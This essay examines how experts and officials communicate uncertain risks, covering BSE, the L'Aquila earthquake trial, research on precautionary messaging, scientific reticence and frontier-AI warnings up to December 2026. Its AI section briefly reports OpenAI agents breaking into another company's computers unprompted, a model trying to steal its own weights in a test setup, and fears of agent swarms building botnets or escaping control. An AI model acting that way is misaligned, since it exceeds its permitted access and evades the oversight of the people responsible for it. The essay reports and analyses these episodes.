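In 1986, British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", which destroys the brains of cattle. The government asked a group of scientists led by the zoologist Richard Southwood whether people could catch it. In February 1989 the group reported that a risk to humans was remote, but that the implications would be "extremely serious" if this judgement was wrong. Over the following years, ministers and officials repeatedly cited the low probability of harm and seldom mentioned its potential severity.

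In 1990 a domestic cat died of a disease similar to BSE. According to the BBC, a later public inquiry found that the death made scientists take the threat to people much more seriously, but that nobody told the public their view had changed. The same year John Gummer, the agriculture minister, fed his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the press. Whenever the public became worried, officials replied that beef was safe to eat and that there was no evidence BSE could pass to humans.

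The first part of that reply was true but meant very little. Similar human brain diseases take years or even decades to appear, so even if beef had already infected thousands of people by 1990, doctors would not have expected to see many cases yet. The absence of patients was therefore almost no evidence that beef was safe.

On 20 March 1996 Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, told Parliament that a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans, had emerged and was probably linked to BSE. The new form eventually killed 178 people in Britain, many of them young.

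The inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000. It concluded that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials believed that the risk was remote. The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers* reports that the inquiry instead found the government "preoccupied" with preventing alarm. The Independent quotes its finding that officials "did not trust the public to adopt as sanguine an attitude" as their own. They feared that the press and dissident scientists would seize on each new finding and start a food scare. The inquiry called this "an approach whose object was sedation", according to The Telegraph.

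The Independent reports that advisory committees also repeatedly watered down their risk assessments to avoid alarming the public, and that the inquiry told future committees not to do this. Ministers therefore received advice that the scientists had already softened, and they softened it again for the public.

The reassurance also weakened the government's own precautions. In 1989 it banned the cattle organs most likely to carry the disease, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food. The inquiry found that the government had not explained to the people carrying out and enforcing the ban that these organs might endanger humans. Slaughtermen who had heard for years that beef was safe had little reason to think that missing a piece of spinal cord could kill someone. In 1995 inspectors found carcasses that had left slaughterhouses with pieces still attached.

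Calling the risk to people from BSE remote may have been reasonable in 1989. But the British government was wrong to leave out how bad the consequences could be, and to keep repeating that estimate after scientists had become more worried. Officials were right that a scare could do great damage, since the European Union banned exports of British beef in 1996. But that ban followed years of reassurance, so it doesn't show how people would have reacted if officials had been open about the uncertainty from the start.

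### L'Aquila in 2009

In the winter and spring of 2009, a long series of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, frightened residents further by predicting larger ones from radon gas, a method most scientists consider unreliable. On 30 March the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more shocks, but one of magnitude 4.1 struck that afternoon.

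Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's national Civil Protection Department, phoned the regional councillor responsible, Daniela Stati, and told her that her staff must never write such a thing. In the rest of the call, quoted in *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019), he said he would send the country's best seismologists to L'Aquila "because we want to reassure and calm people". He told her they would say that a hundred tremors were better than silence because they released energy, so the big earthquake would never come.

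This theory is wrong. An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases about 2,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.1, so the tremors had released only a tiny fraction of the energy of a large earthquake. They also made a large one somewhat more likely. But Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, repeated the theory in a television interview on 31 March, before the experts had met. According to Nature's *Italian court finds seismologists guilty of manslaughter*, he said that the scientific community "tells me there is no danger". Prompted by the interviewer, he suggested that people relax with a glass of wine.

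The experts were more careful when they met that evening. According to minutes quoted by the Geological Society, Enzo Boschi, the president of Italy's geophysics institute, called a large earthquake "improbable, although not impossible". Franco Barberi, who chaired the meeting, saw no reason to treat the small tremors as the start of something bigger, but he warned that a large earthquake would come sooner or later and that stronger buildings were the only defence. They all agreed that nobody can predict earthquakes. Stati thanked them for statements that would let her reassure the public, and the meeting ended after an hour.

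Residents wanted to know whether it was safe to sleep indoors. The experts' answer that nobody can predict earthquakes was a good reason not to believe Giuliani, but it did not help residents decide where to sleep. Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake* (2013) reports a later calculation that the short-term chance of a strong earthquake had risen to around 0.1%, about 100 times the usual level. The figure is rough because it depends on what counts as strong and how many days the forecast covers, but nobody gave residents a similar estimate.

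A 0.1% chance of a deadly earthquake would not have justified evacuating the city. Even assuming the death toll that followed, the expected loss was about 0.3 deaths among 72,000 people. But a night in the car is a small inconvenience for a family, and people in L'Aquila traditionally slept outdoors after a noticeable shock. A family in an old house with fresh cracks could reasonably have followed this custom while a family in a sound new building stayed in bed.

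Two more shocks hit the city, one late on 5 April and the other shortly after midnight. At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors argued that 29 of them would have gone outside after the earlier shocks if officials had not reassured them. They brought manslaughter charges against De Bernardinis and the six experts who had attended the meeting.

| Court | Six experts | De Bernardinis |
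|---|---|---|
| Trial court, October 2012 | Guilty, six years in prison | Guilty, six years in prison |
| Appeal court, November 2014 | Cleared | Guilty, sentence cut to two years |
| Supreme Court, November 2015 | Acquittals upheld | Conviction upheld |

The appeal court suspended De Bernardinis's sentence, so he did not go to prison (Mackinnon, 2014). *Opening Editorial*, a commentary on the first verdict, argues that the experts were accused of knowing that a small risk of a major earthquake remained and failing to tell people. Many scientists and journalists instead described the case as a trial for failing to predict an earthquake.

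The trial judge held that the experts shared a duty to inform the public fairly and should have corrected misleading statements. He also faulted them for ignoring how many people lived in weak buildings. The appeal judges disagreed on both points, ruling that the experts were only advising the Civil Protection Department, that their analysis of the tremors was scientifically correct, and that the department alone was responsible for what it told the public. The Supreme Court agreed with the appeal judges.

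Researchers still disagree about the experts' part in the reassuring message. *The l'Aquila trial*, by Cocco, Cultrera and colleagues, argues that the message did not originate at the meeting, and the timing of the interview supports this. Imperiale and Vanclay suspect some of the experts of complicity or naivety, partly because two of them phoned Bertolaso that night to say that the meeting "went as instructed". In a later case, judges refused compensation to the families of students who had died. According to L'Indipendente (2024), they found that the evidence did not show that the experts other than De Bernardinis had set out to calm the population.

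An official used the experts' authority to support a claim they had not made, and none of them publicly corrected it during the next week. An adviser can reduce this danger by writing the sentence she wants the minister to use in public and checking it against what the minister's office says. If the two differ, she should say so quickly, because residents deciding where to sleep will have heard only the official's version.

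### Whether precautions frighten people

The officials in both countries feared that candour would cause alarm. Some researchers have found that precautions can also alarm people, even when officials introduce them to calm public fears. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) tested this in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* for radiation from mobile phones and their masts, which many people suspected of harming health.

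In Wiedemann and Schütz's first experiment, 246 students and employees of an Austrian university read that current exposure limits protected the public adequately. Three quarters of them also read about a precaution, such as keeping masts away from schools or tightening the limits. They felt more threatened on average than the rest. Wiedemann and Schütz think that readers took the precaution as a sign that the danger might be real. A second experiment, with 84 people, described a different precaution, involving residents in choosing sites for masts. Reading about this did not clearly change how threatened people felt, but it lowered their trust that the authorities were protecting public health.

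Half the participants in each experiment also read that some scientists saw substantial uncertainties about whether the existing protection was enough. This had no significant effect on how threatened they felt. BSE officials could have taken some comfort from that result, but it too doesn't rule out an effect. With about 123 people in each half of the first experiment, Wiedemann and Schütz would have missed an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation about half the time.

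The finding that precautions cause alarm is also uncertain. *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, a 2016 follow-up, found that adding precautionary advice to a message saying that the limits were safe did not make people think the risk was greater. The original effect was small, and it may depend on the audience or the wording.

Even if precautions raise concern, the public may have been too calm before. A shopper in 1990 who became more worried about beef after learning about the cat would have moved closer to the scientists' view. Researchers would have to compare people's estimates of the risk with the evidence to find out whether a precaution causes excessive alarm, but Wiedemann and Schütz asked only how threatened people felt. The 2016 experiment also asked how dangerous people thought phone calls were with and without the recommended precautions. Asking about both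 can distinguish someone who has become frightened of phones from someone who has learned that a headset reduces exposure.

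## Whether experts should strengthen or soften a warning for effect

British and Italian officials softened their messages to keep people calm. Many people who warn about a danger are tempted to strengthen theirs to get somebody to act. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider called this a "double ethical bind". Scientists promise to tell the whole truth with all its caveats, but they also want to prevent disasters, and the news has little room for caveats. Critics often quote his remark that scientists have to "offer up scary scenarios" as a confession. In the full passage, which Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues reprint in *Climate change prediction* (2013), Schneider says that each scientist must balance being effective against being honest, and ends, "I hope that means being both."

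Strategic overstatement means presenting a danger as greater than one believes it to be in order to get a response, and strategic understatement means presenting it as smaller. Someone who believes an alarming estimate and states it plainly is doing neither, even if the estimate is wrong.

### The case for strengthening a warning

People who campaign about the dangers of AI have argued online over whether their own side raises false alarms. One campaigner asked publicly for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none. But some groups had proposed strict rules for models that were already in wide use, and the campaigner thought this had damaged the movement's credibility, although proposing a rule is not predicting a disaster. The campaigner advised emphasising uncertainty. An opponent replied that hedged language does not produce urgent political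 action, and that sounding too confident would hurt campaigners' credibility only with technical experts, not with the public or governments. This opponent put the chance of doom at about 90% and was willing to be embarrassed if it never came.

The argument for using confident language in warnings could also justify overstatement, even if its proponents don't mean to defend lying. It would do so if officials ignore hedged warnings, inaction does far more harm than overreaction, and lost credibility matters little.

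There is little evidence that officials ignore a warning because it states its uncertainty. In the trust experiments, a numerical range barely affected trust in the source, and students in the frost experiment made better decisions when they saw a probability. None of these studies measured political urgency, so a parliament may still respond only to bold claims. However, a warning can become bolder after it leaves the adviser, as the 1976 swine flu memo did on its way to President Ford. Any exaggeration in the original memo would have added to that distortion.

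The cost-loss rule already accounts for the fact that inaction often costs far more than overreaction, so exaggerating a risk to a minister who follows the rule either changes nothing or makes the decision worse. If a $1 million precaution would prevent a $100 million disaster, the minister should act when the probability of disaster is above 1%. An adviser who believes the probability is 2% can say so, and the minister will act without any exaggeration. If she believes it is 0.5% but says 5%, the minister spends $1 million on protection worth $500,000 on average.

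Officials seem to respond too weakly to large numbers, so an adviser could reasonably argue for inflating her figures to offset this bias. But the correction stops working once officials notice it. If they learn that advisers multiply their estimates by five, they will divide by five and read an honest 5% as 1%. A better way to correct the bias is to compare the disaster with a familiar one.

Credibility matters more when more warnings are still to come. Suppose exaggerating a warning raises the chance that a minister acts on it from 30% to 50%, but once she finds out, her chance of acting on each of five later warnings falls from 30% to 20%. On average, the adviser gains 0.2 responses now and loses 0.5 later, which is a net loss if all six warnings are equally important. If there will be no later warnings, the adviser loses nothing. A campaigner who expects AI to kill everyone within a few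 years could therefore choose to sacrifice credibility for effect now, but that reasoning is only as sound as the forecast, which the minister is trying to assess.

A campaigner who exaggerates a warning may accept the risk to their own reputation, but they also put other experts' reputations at risk. Officials tend to think of "AI experts" or "vaccine scientists" as a group, so an adviser who exaggerated nothing may find the next minister harder to convince. Research on false alarms doesn't settle how large this effect is, since it mostly concerns honest mistakes, and being caught in a deliberate exaggeration presumably does more damage.

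### The case for softening a warning

Experts and officials soften warnings to prevent panic, to protect an institution's standing, and because their profession values restraint.

The fear of panic is mostly misplaced. Sociologists have studied disasters since the 1950s and have rarely found mass panic, although expensive scares do happen, as when shoppers stop buying a food. The fear is even less relevant to a private briefing, where the audience is a minister rather than the public. An adviser who softens that briefing to prevent public alarm is deciding for the minister what the public can bear. In the BSE case, this left ministers with advice that was already too mild.

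Institutions have a better reason for caution when many different people rely on them. The philosopher Stephen John argued in 2015 that scientists who address a large, mixed audience should assert only what meets a high and fixed standard of evidence. A campaigner and an oil company can then both accept the claim, even though they disagree about which errors matter most. The drawback is that scientists would leave out anything below the standard, including a 10% chance of a catastrophe that a coastal planner would want to know about.

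### Scientific reticence

James Hansen, then head of NASA's climate institute in New York, thought that professional restraint was hiding the danger of sea level rise. *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen, 2007) describes a court case in which a lawyer for car manufacturers asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. Hansen could not, although glaciologists had privately told him they were deeply concerned. After a conference in 1989, participants told a journalist that most of them would say in a secret ballot that greenhouse warming had probably begun. They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress things they were reluctant to say themselves.

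Hansen suggests that scientists worry more about "crying wolf" than about "fiddling while Rome burns" because the first danger is more immediate. A scientist who sounds too alarmed can expect criticism within weeks, while blame for staying silent may take decades.

His main example was the IPCC's 2007 projection that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The projection left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because its authors thought nobody understood them well enough to give a number. The authors stated this in the report, but many journalists reported that the IPCC had reduced its forecast. According to Brysse and colleagues, the authors had considered presenting their figures as a probable lower bound, which would have been just as scientifically cautious and much harder to misread.

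Later work supports Hansen's complaint better than it supports his numbers. The IPCC's 2021 report, which did include changes in ice flow, gave likely ranges of sea-level rise from 28 centimetres to about a metre, depending on emissions. To illustrate the danger, Hansen had assumed that the ice sheets would add one centimetre in the decade to 2015 and that this would double every decade, which comes to about five metres by 2095. He admitted that he could not prove the doubling time. Satellite records up to 2020 show the ice sheets adding roughly a millimetre a year, about half the rate he assumed for the decade after 2015. BioEd Online reports that his outspokenness had dismayed other scientists, who thought him impatient with the caution inherent in science. Yet he thought reticence suited the IPCC, as a body that speaks for thousands of scientists, and asked for a separate, plainly written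 report from the US National Academy of Sciences.

Brysse and colleagues compared earlier climate predictions with what had happened, looking for a general pattern they called "erring on the side of least drama". In 2001, the IPCC had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer ice shrank faster than the models had predicted. Temperatures rose about as much as expected. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, had overestimated both warming and sea level rise, but Brysse and colleagues found that the predictions in later reports were either accurate or too low. One ozone scientist told them that many IPCC authors' best guesses were more severe than the figures in the report.

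Political attacks on climate scientists could explain this, but Brysse and colleagues think scientific culture also contributes, because scientists demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one. They point out that geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs partly because it seemed too sensational, even though no industry was pressing them to reject it.

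The evidence for a bias towards least drama is suggestive but not strong. It covers a handful of quantities, and several of the studies used overlapping data. A sea-level forecast may be too low because the models lack a process, not because anyone wanted to avoid drama. Two of the same researchers repeated the claim with Dale Jamieson in a Guardian article excerpted by Daily Kos (2019), but this is not independent confirmation. ConservationBytes' *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (2019) counted the certainty terms in an IPCC report and found that intermediate ones predominated. That could show timidity, but a well-calibrated report would also use mostly intermediate terms if much of the evidence were middling.

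Scientists have some reason to fear issuing a warning that proves wrong. On 3 February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. They had measured high levels of the chlorine compound that destroys ozone, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of deliberately creating a panic. An unnamed NASA spokesman said afterwards that the agency would not issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". Yet the warning had been reasonable, and an ozone hole did open over the Arctic in 2011. The warning may also have done some good. Eight days after the warning, President George H. W. Bush brought forward the date for ending US production of most ozone-destroying chemicals.

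### Inductive risk

Some philosophers argue that scientists cannot keep values out of their conclusions. Any decision to accept or reject a claim carries inductive risk, the risk of being wrong, and how much evidence is enough depends on how bad each error would be. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) compares the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Testing cannot make either claim certain, but a scientist should demand far more evidence about the drug because a mistake could kill people. Rudner concludes that scientists make moral judgements as part of their job, because the job includes accepting and rejecting claims.

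The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let others decide. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor who plans to give it to children should demand more certainty that it is safe than a vet who plans to give it to animals. Both can use the same probability, even though a single verdict of "safe" would not suit them both. Under the cost-loss rule, the adviser likewise supplies the probability, p, and the minister supplies the costs.

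Rudner had anticipated the objection. He argued that reporting a probability of 2% means accepting the claim that it is 2%, which needs enough evidence like any other claim. Jeffrey could answer that having a degree of belief is not the same as accepting a claim about it. In 2000, Heather Douglas gave a more practical reason why probabilities don't remove the problem. Researchers had fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours leads to more false alarms, while counting them as healthy leads to more missed cancers. Any probability of cancer calculated from the slides depends on how the pathologist classified them.

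Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics exposed weaknesses in Rudner's argument but tries to repair it for people who advise governments. Unlike a scientist's private beliefs, the advice she announces is a public decision, and she usually has to fit it into a form that somebody else has chosen. For example, an adviser who thinks a probability lies between 5% and 15% could call the event "very unlikely" (0–10%) or "unlikely" (0–33%) on the IPCC's scale. The first may understate the danger and the second may overstate it, so she has to consider which mistake would be worse.

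Defenders of value-free advice reply that an expert can avoid the choice by hedging more carefully. She can write "5% to 15%", or give one risk estimate that counts borderline slides as tumours and another that doesn't. This works well for the few choices that matter most, but it can't work for all of them, because a study contains hundreds of small decisions, and choosing which ones to mention is another decision of the same kind.

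### Adviser and advocate

Inductive risk does not justify exaggerating a warning. In later work, Douglas distinguished between using values to decide how much evidence is enough and treating values as evidence. An adviser may reasonably say that she is reporting a risk now, on weak evidence, because a mistake could kill thousands, but she should not raise her estimate of the probability for that reason, since the number of possible deaths doesn't make the event more likely.

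If an expert raises her estimate of a risk because many people could die, others may adjust for the same deaths again. Suppose her honest estimate is 1 in 1,000 and she reports 1 in 100 to be on the safe side. An official who does the same tells the minister 1 in 10, which is a hundred times too high, and the minister then applies a low threshold for action because the stakes are high. Nobody needs to be dishonest for this to happen. The safety margin should be applied only once, preferably in the minister's threshold, because voters can hold the minister responsible for it.

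An adviser helps a policymaker decide, and so includes evidence that weakens the case for action, while an advocate tries to obtain a particular decision. An expert can do both if the policymaker can tell advice from advocacy. An expert who says "I put the risk at about 2%, and most of my colleagues put it lower" is giving advice. Adding "I would ban it" is advocacy, which a minister may welcome as long as the expert's wish for a ban did not influence the estimate.

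### Emphasis, examples and misstatement

An adviser with an hour to brief a minister has to leave out most of what she knows, so she must choose what to emphasise. If she puts the chance of a disaster at 2%, she can truthfully open with the possible death toll or with the 98% chance that nothing happens. A fair test is whether the minister comes away with roughly the same estimate as hers. If the minister leaves thinking the chance is 30%, the adviser has misled the minister.

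Some campaigners want to emphasise a different harm. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 people in the United States. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, while those about human extinction did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore advise campaigners to lead with familiar harms, expecting this to create public demand for rules that also reduce the larger dangers.

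The test supports this plan less strongly than it seems to. It only ranked the messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked message could still persuade people, and it did not measure whether anyone signed a petition or wrote to a representative. It also sampled the public, whereas a minister's staff may care more about a catastrophe than about a story they have already read in the newspaper.

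Leading with jobs is honest if the adviser believes AI threatens them, but the minister may then respond to that harm alone. A retraining scheme for office workers would do nothing to stop someone using a model to make a weapon, so an adviser who is mainly worried about weapons has to say so at some point. Vivid examples can also mislead. Trippenbach and colleagues note that a widely reported suicide linked to a chatbot makes people think such deaths are more common than they may be, but still recommend using such stories. An adviser who tells one should say how many such cases there are, or that nobody knows.

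A warning can mislead by leaving out context, even if its numbers are correct. Campaigners argued online about a social-media post that described an AI model trying to steal its own weights. The post left out that researchers had set up the situation to see what the model would do. One of those researchers thought the post was misleading, while another reader thought it was a fair summary. The omission matters because a minister would respond differently to a laboratory result than to an escape attempt in ordinary use.

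### The challenge to openness

Most guidance tells experts to be open about how they reached their conclusions. In a 2018 article in *Social Epistemology*, Stephen John argued that openness can mislead the many people who believe that real scientists never quarrel, hesitate or make judgement calls. When hackers published emails by British climate scientists in 2009, readers with this belief saw ordinary disagreements and shortcuts and wrongly concluded that the results were unreliable. John reasons that if experts speak to help others learn what is well supported, they don't always have a duty to show how they work. He raises similar doubts about sincerity, since an expert who speaks for her field may need to report what meets its standards rather than what she personally believes.

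John is right that openness can mislead people. But the emails caused damage partly because scientists had not chosen to release them, and people see secrecy as a sign of guilt when they discover it. Experts are also poor judges of when the public can't cope with the truth, as the BSE inquiry found. Instead of withholding information, experts could correct the public's false picture of science, though this takes years and won't help in an emergency.

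John's argument is weakest for ministers. A minister has staff who can ask questions, and she has to defend her decision to people who will look for whatever the adviser left out. In a briefing, the adviser can resolve the conflict over sincerity by giving both views: "The panel's agreed range is 18 to 59 centimetres. It leaves out rapid ice loss, and I personally expect more." Even on John's own terms, leaving out the disputes behind an estimate is very different from changing the estimate.

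### The warner's interests

A minister also has to consider what a warner stands to gain. A warning is good evidence of danger if the warner would probably have stayed silent if there were no danger. Suppose the minister initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a product is dangerous, then hears from one of three people. The chances of each person issuing a warning are invented for this example.

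| Warner | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Probability of danger after a warning | Probability of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Has no stake | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Loses from alarm | 50% | 2% | 74% | 5% |

A self-interested warning should still slightly raise the minister's estimate of the risk. The warnings that deserve the most weight come from people who lose by making them, such as an engineer who criticises her own company's product. Silence from a company that would lose sales by warning is only weak evidence of safety. Likewise, whether an AI firm profits from alarm depends on what it loses by issuing a particular warning.

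It can be hard to tell whether someone gains from exaggerating a risk or from playing it down. Critics of climate science say that researchers exaggerate to win funding. Hansen reports that scientists who played down the danger did better, and that the US Department of Energy withdrew a decision to fund his group after the group published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels. His experience is only one case and doesn't settle the question, but it shows that a minister can't assume that raising alarm brings in funding. Political interests differ too, since an opposition party gains from a scandal and a government gains from calm.

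A warner's interests should also make policymakers more skeptical of her remedy than of her data. In the late 1880s Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, campaigned against the alternating current sold by his rival George Westinghouse. The danger was real. In 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in New York's overhead wires in front of a crowd. Edison wanted restrictions on his rival's system, even though cities could make it acceptably safe by insulating and burying the wires. A minister had reason to heed Edison's warning despite his commercial interest, but trusting him completely would have meant banning the technology that most of the world now uses.

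Disclosing a conflict of interest helps less than people expect. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other participants guess the value of a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this inflated their advice more than those who did not, and the guessers failed to discount it enough. A minister who learns that an expert has a conflict of interest should therefore ask someone without one to check the evidence, especially if the warning rests on judgement rather than on data that others can examine.

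## Warnings about frontier AI from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence warning that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), the signatories included hundreds of researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

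The sentence gives a severity, extinction, but no probability, timeframe or evidence. Someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it, just as President Ford's scientists could all raise their hands. It was still useful as an opening warning, because many officials had never heard a serious person mention the danger, and the signatures showed that the people building AI took it seriously. But it proposed no particular measure, so a minister who was persuaded would not have known what to do next.

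In April 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, brought four researchers together at the Capitol to discuss the dangers of AI. All four agreed that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research led to modern AI, was not exaggerating when he put the odds of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. Their agreement is weak evidence, since Sanders had convened the event to raise the alarm. One of the four, the physicist Max Tegmark, gave a figure "a lot higher than 20%" for a different event, the collapse of civilisation if AI develops without regulation. Another, David Krueger, complained that governments had done little in response to three years of warnings. Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, blamed weak international rules partly on uncertainty about the risks.

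### Three official assessments

Official reviews discuss the evidence in much more detail than the 2023 statement did. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, covers each danger separately and describes in words what tests have found, what has happened in the real world and what nobody has measured. Where experts disagree, as they do about whether people could lose control of AI, Bengio and colleagues present the competing views instead of averaging them. The report gives no overall probability of catastrophe and recommends no policies.

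A minister can learn from this which dangers have already caused harm and which are still forecasts. But without a common scale like the IPCC's, she can't easily tell whether "limited" evidence about one danger is weaker than "growing" evidence about another.

Bengio and colleagues judge that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control, so people who think the fears are overblown also cite the report. The citation is fair but incomplete. The report also describes the systems as improving in relevant abilities, such as working without supervision, and its judgement covers only the systems that existed when it was written. Five months later, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers without anyone telling them to. OpenAI contained them, so the judgement may still be right, but anyone quoting it in December 2026 should give its date.

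*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) came from academics whom Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice after he vetoed a strict AI safety bill. It argues that evidence of risk can include simulations and the history of other industries, as well as harm that has already happened. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. The report cites tobacco and fossil fuel companies as firms that knew about harms before the public did.

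The group said it did not know whether the people who expect the most extreme risks are right, but that the consequences of inaction would be very serious if they are. It described the severity of these risks without estimating their probability. Most of its proposals suit this uncertainty because they produce information. They include publishing safety practices, letting outsiders test models, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. A state can adopt these measures without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe, and California passed a similar law, SB 53, in September 2025.

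The UN panel's July 2026 assessment is most useful on the sources of evidence, which are mainly the developers. It recommends addressing the evidence dilemma by getting better evidence sooner. Governments that disagree about the danger can support this, but it offers little help to a minister who has to decide this month whether to restrict a model.

### "Cannot rule out" and three time horizons

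On 7 August 2026, OpenAI again used the phrase that testers favoured, announcing that it "could not rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released, would reach "Critical", the highest level on its scale of cybersecurity danger. On 1 September it classed the model as Critical. The classification would have badly surprised a reader who knew the phrase from US intelligence, where it can mean a remote chance.

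The phrase "cannot rule out" has almost no value as a forecast, because it can come before a positive finding, a negative one or none at all. Developers used it in 2025 about biological weapons, and the trial of novices in a laboratory then left the question open. OpenAI could have added how likely it thought a Critical rating was and when it expected to know. If it had written "about even odds, and we will finish testing within a month", governments could have started preparing in August.

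The Critical label also did not indicate what would happen next. Two days after applying it, OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers, with its more dangerous cyber abilities restricted. A legislator might reasonably have assumed that a company would not release a model in its highest danger category. Like the WHO's pandemic phases, the label described one property of the hazard, and the public had to learn the consequences separately.

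METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and called none of them robust.

Three values for one model on one measure must reflect different ways of measuring or counting, so publishing all of them shows readers that the answer depends on the method. This is more honest than choosing one, but it makes selective quotation easy. A journalist can quote the largest value to make a story alarming, and a company can quote the smallest to avoid regulation. An official can still treat the three as a range and check whether they all fall on the same side of the threshold for her decision.

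### September to December 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested, so resigning probably cost him money. The same month Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI follow human intentions, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

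Hubinger's and Hinton's figures are similar but cover different periods. Sanders has described Hinton's 10–20% as a forecast for "a few decades", according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. If that means thirty years and the risk is the same every year, the annual risk is 0.35% to 0.74%. On the same assumption, Hubinger's 10% in ten years is at least 1.05% a year. Neither man necessarily thinks the risk is constant, but a minister planning for the next five years should notice the difference.

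In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of new AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also pointed to the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

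Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents "could be capable" of building a botnet is one of the most specific of the period. It includes a stated harm, a sum of money and a deadline between March and September 2027, but no probability. It also assumes that the swarm would have greater abilities but the same willingness to attack, and Amodei doesn't estimate how likely that combination is. If no botnet has appeared by the deadline, that won't prove him wrong, because he claimed only that a swarm could be capable of building one. Testers could check that claim by giving a swarm of agents a simulated network to attack.

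Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available at the time. He believes current models are good subjects for study, and that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the cost-loss rule, he thinks a delay would now avert a larger share of the loss.

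That autumn Hinton briefed members of Congress, and on 13 October a group of scientists published a joint letter of warning. At a briefing, legislators can ask what a number means, whereas a joint letter has more names behind it but can only use wording that every signatory accepts.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and rules that tie the pace of development to safety. He also rejected the idea that AI comes with a "fixed, random probability of disaster". He argued that the size of the risks depends on what developers and governments do, and that "the right choices" can make them "very small".

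He is right that no single probability can describe a danger that policy can change. But the solution is to give a separate estimate for each policy, such as "5% under present rules and 2% with mandatory testing" (these figures are invented). Without such estimates, legislators can't tell whether "very small" means 1% or one in a million, or whether the five principles would remove most of the danger or hardly any.

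Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published their own essay the same day. They proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

Two days later Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency". Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he saw "a real possibility" that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. He wants to ban superintelligent AI, which would surpass human abilities, and to pause work on other advanced systems until new safety rules are in place. He said his critics might be right, but he would "rather be safe than sorry". This is the strong precautionary principle, and Sunstein's objection that precaution has risks of its own applies to it.

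Sanders compared AI with a toy that injures children and a restaurant that makes its customers sick. Inspectors close such a restaurant because they can count its sick customers, but nobody can yet count the victims of superintelligence. Drug approval would have been a better comparison, because regulators demand tests before anyone takes the drug.

| Warning | Probability | Severity | Confidence | Evidence offered | Action requested |
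|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None | Extinction | Not stated | None beyond the signatures | Make the risk a global priority |
| OpenAI on Astra, August 2026 | "Cannot rule out" | Top level of its cybersecurity scale | Question still open | Its own assessment | None; it tightened its own controls |
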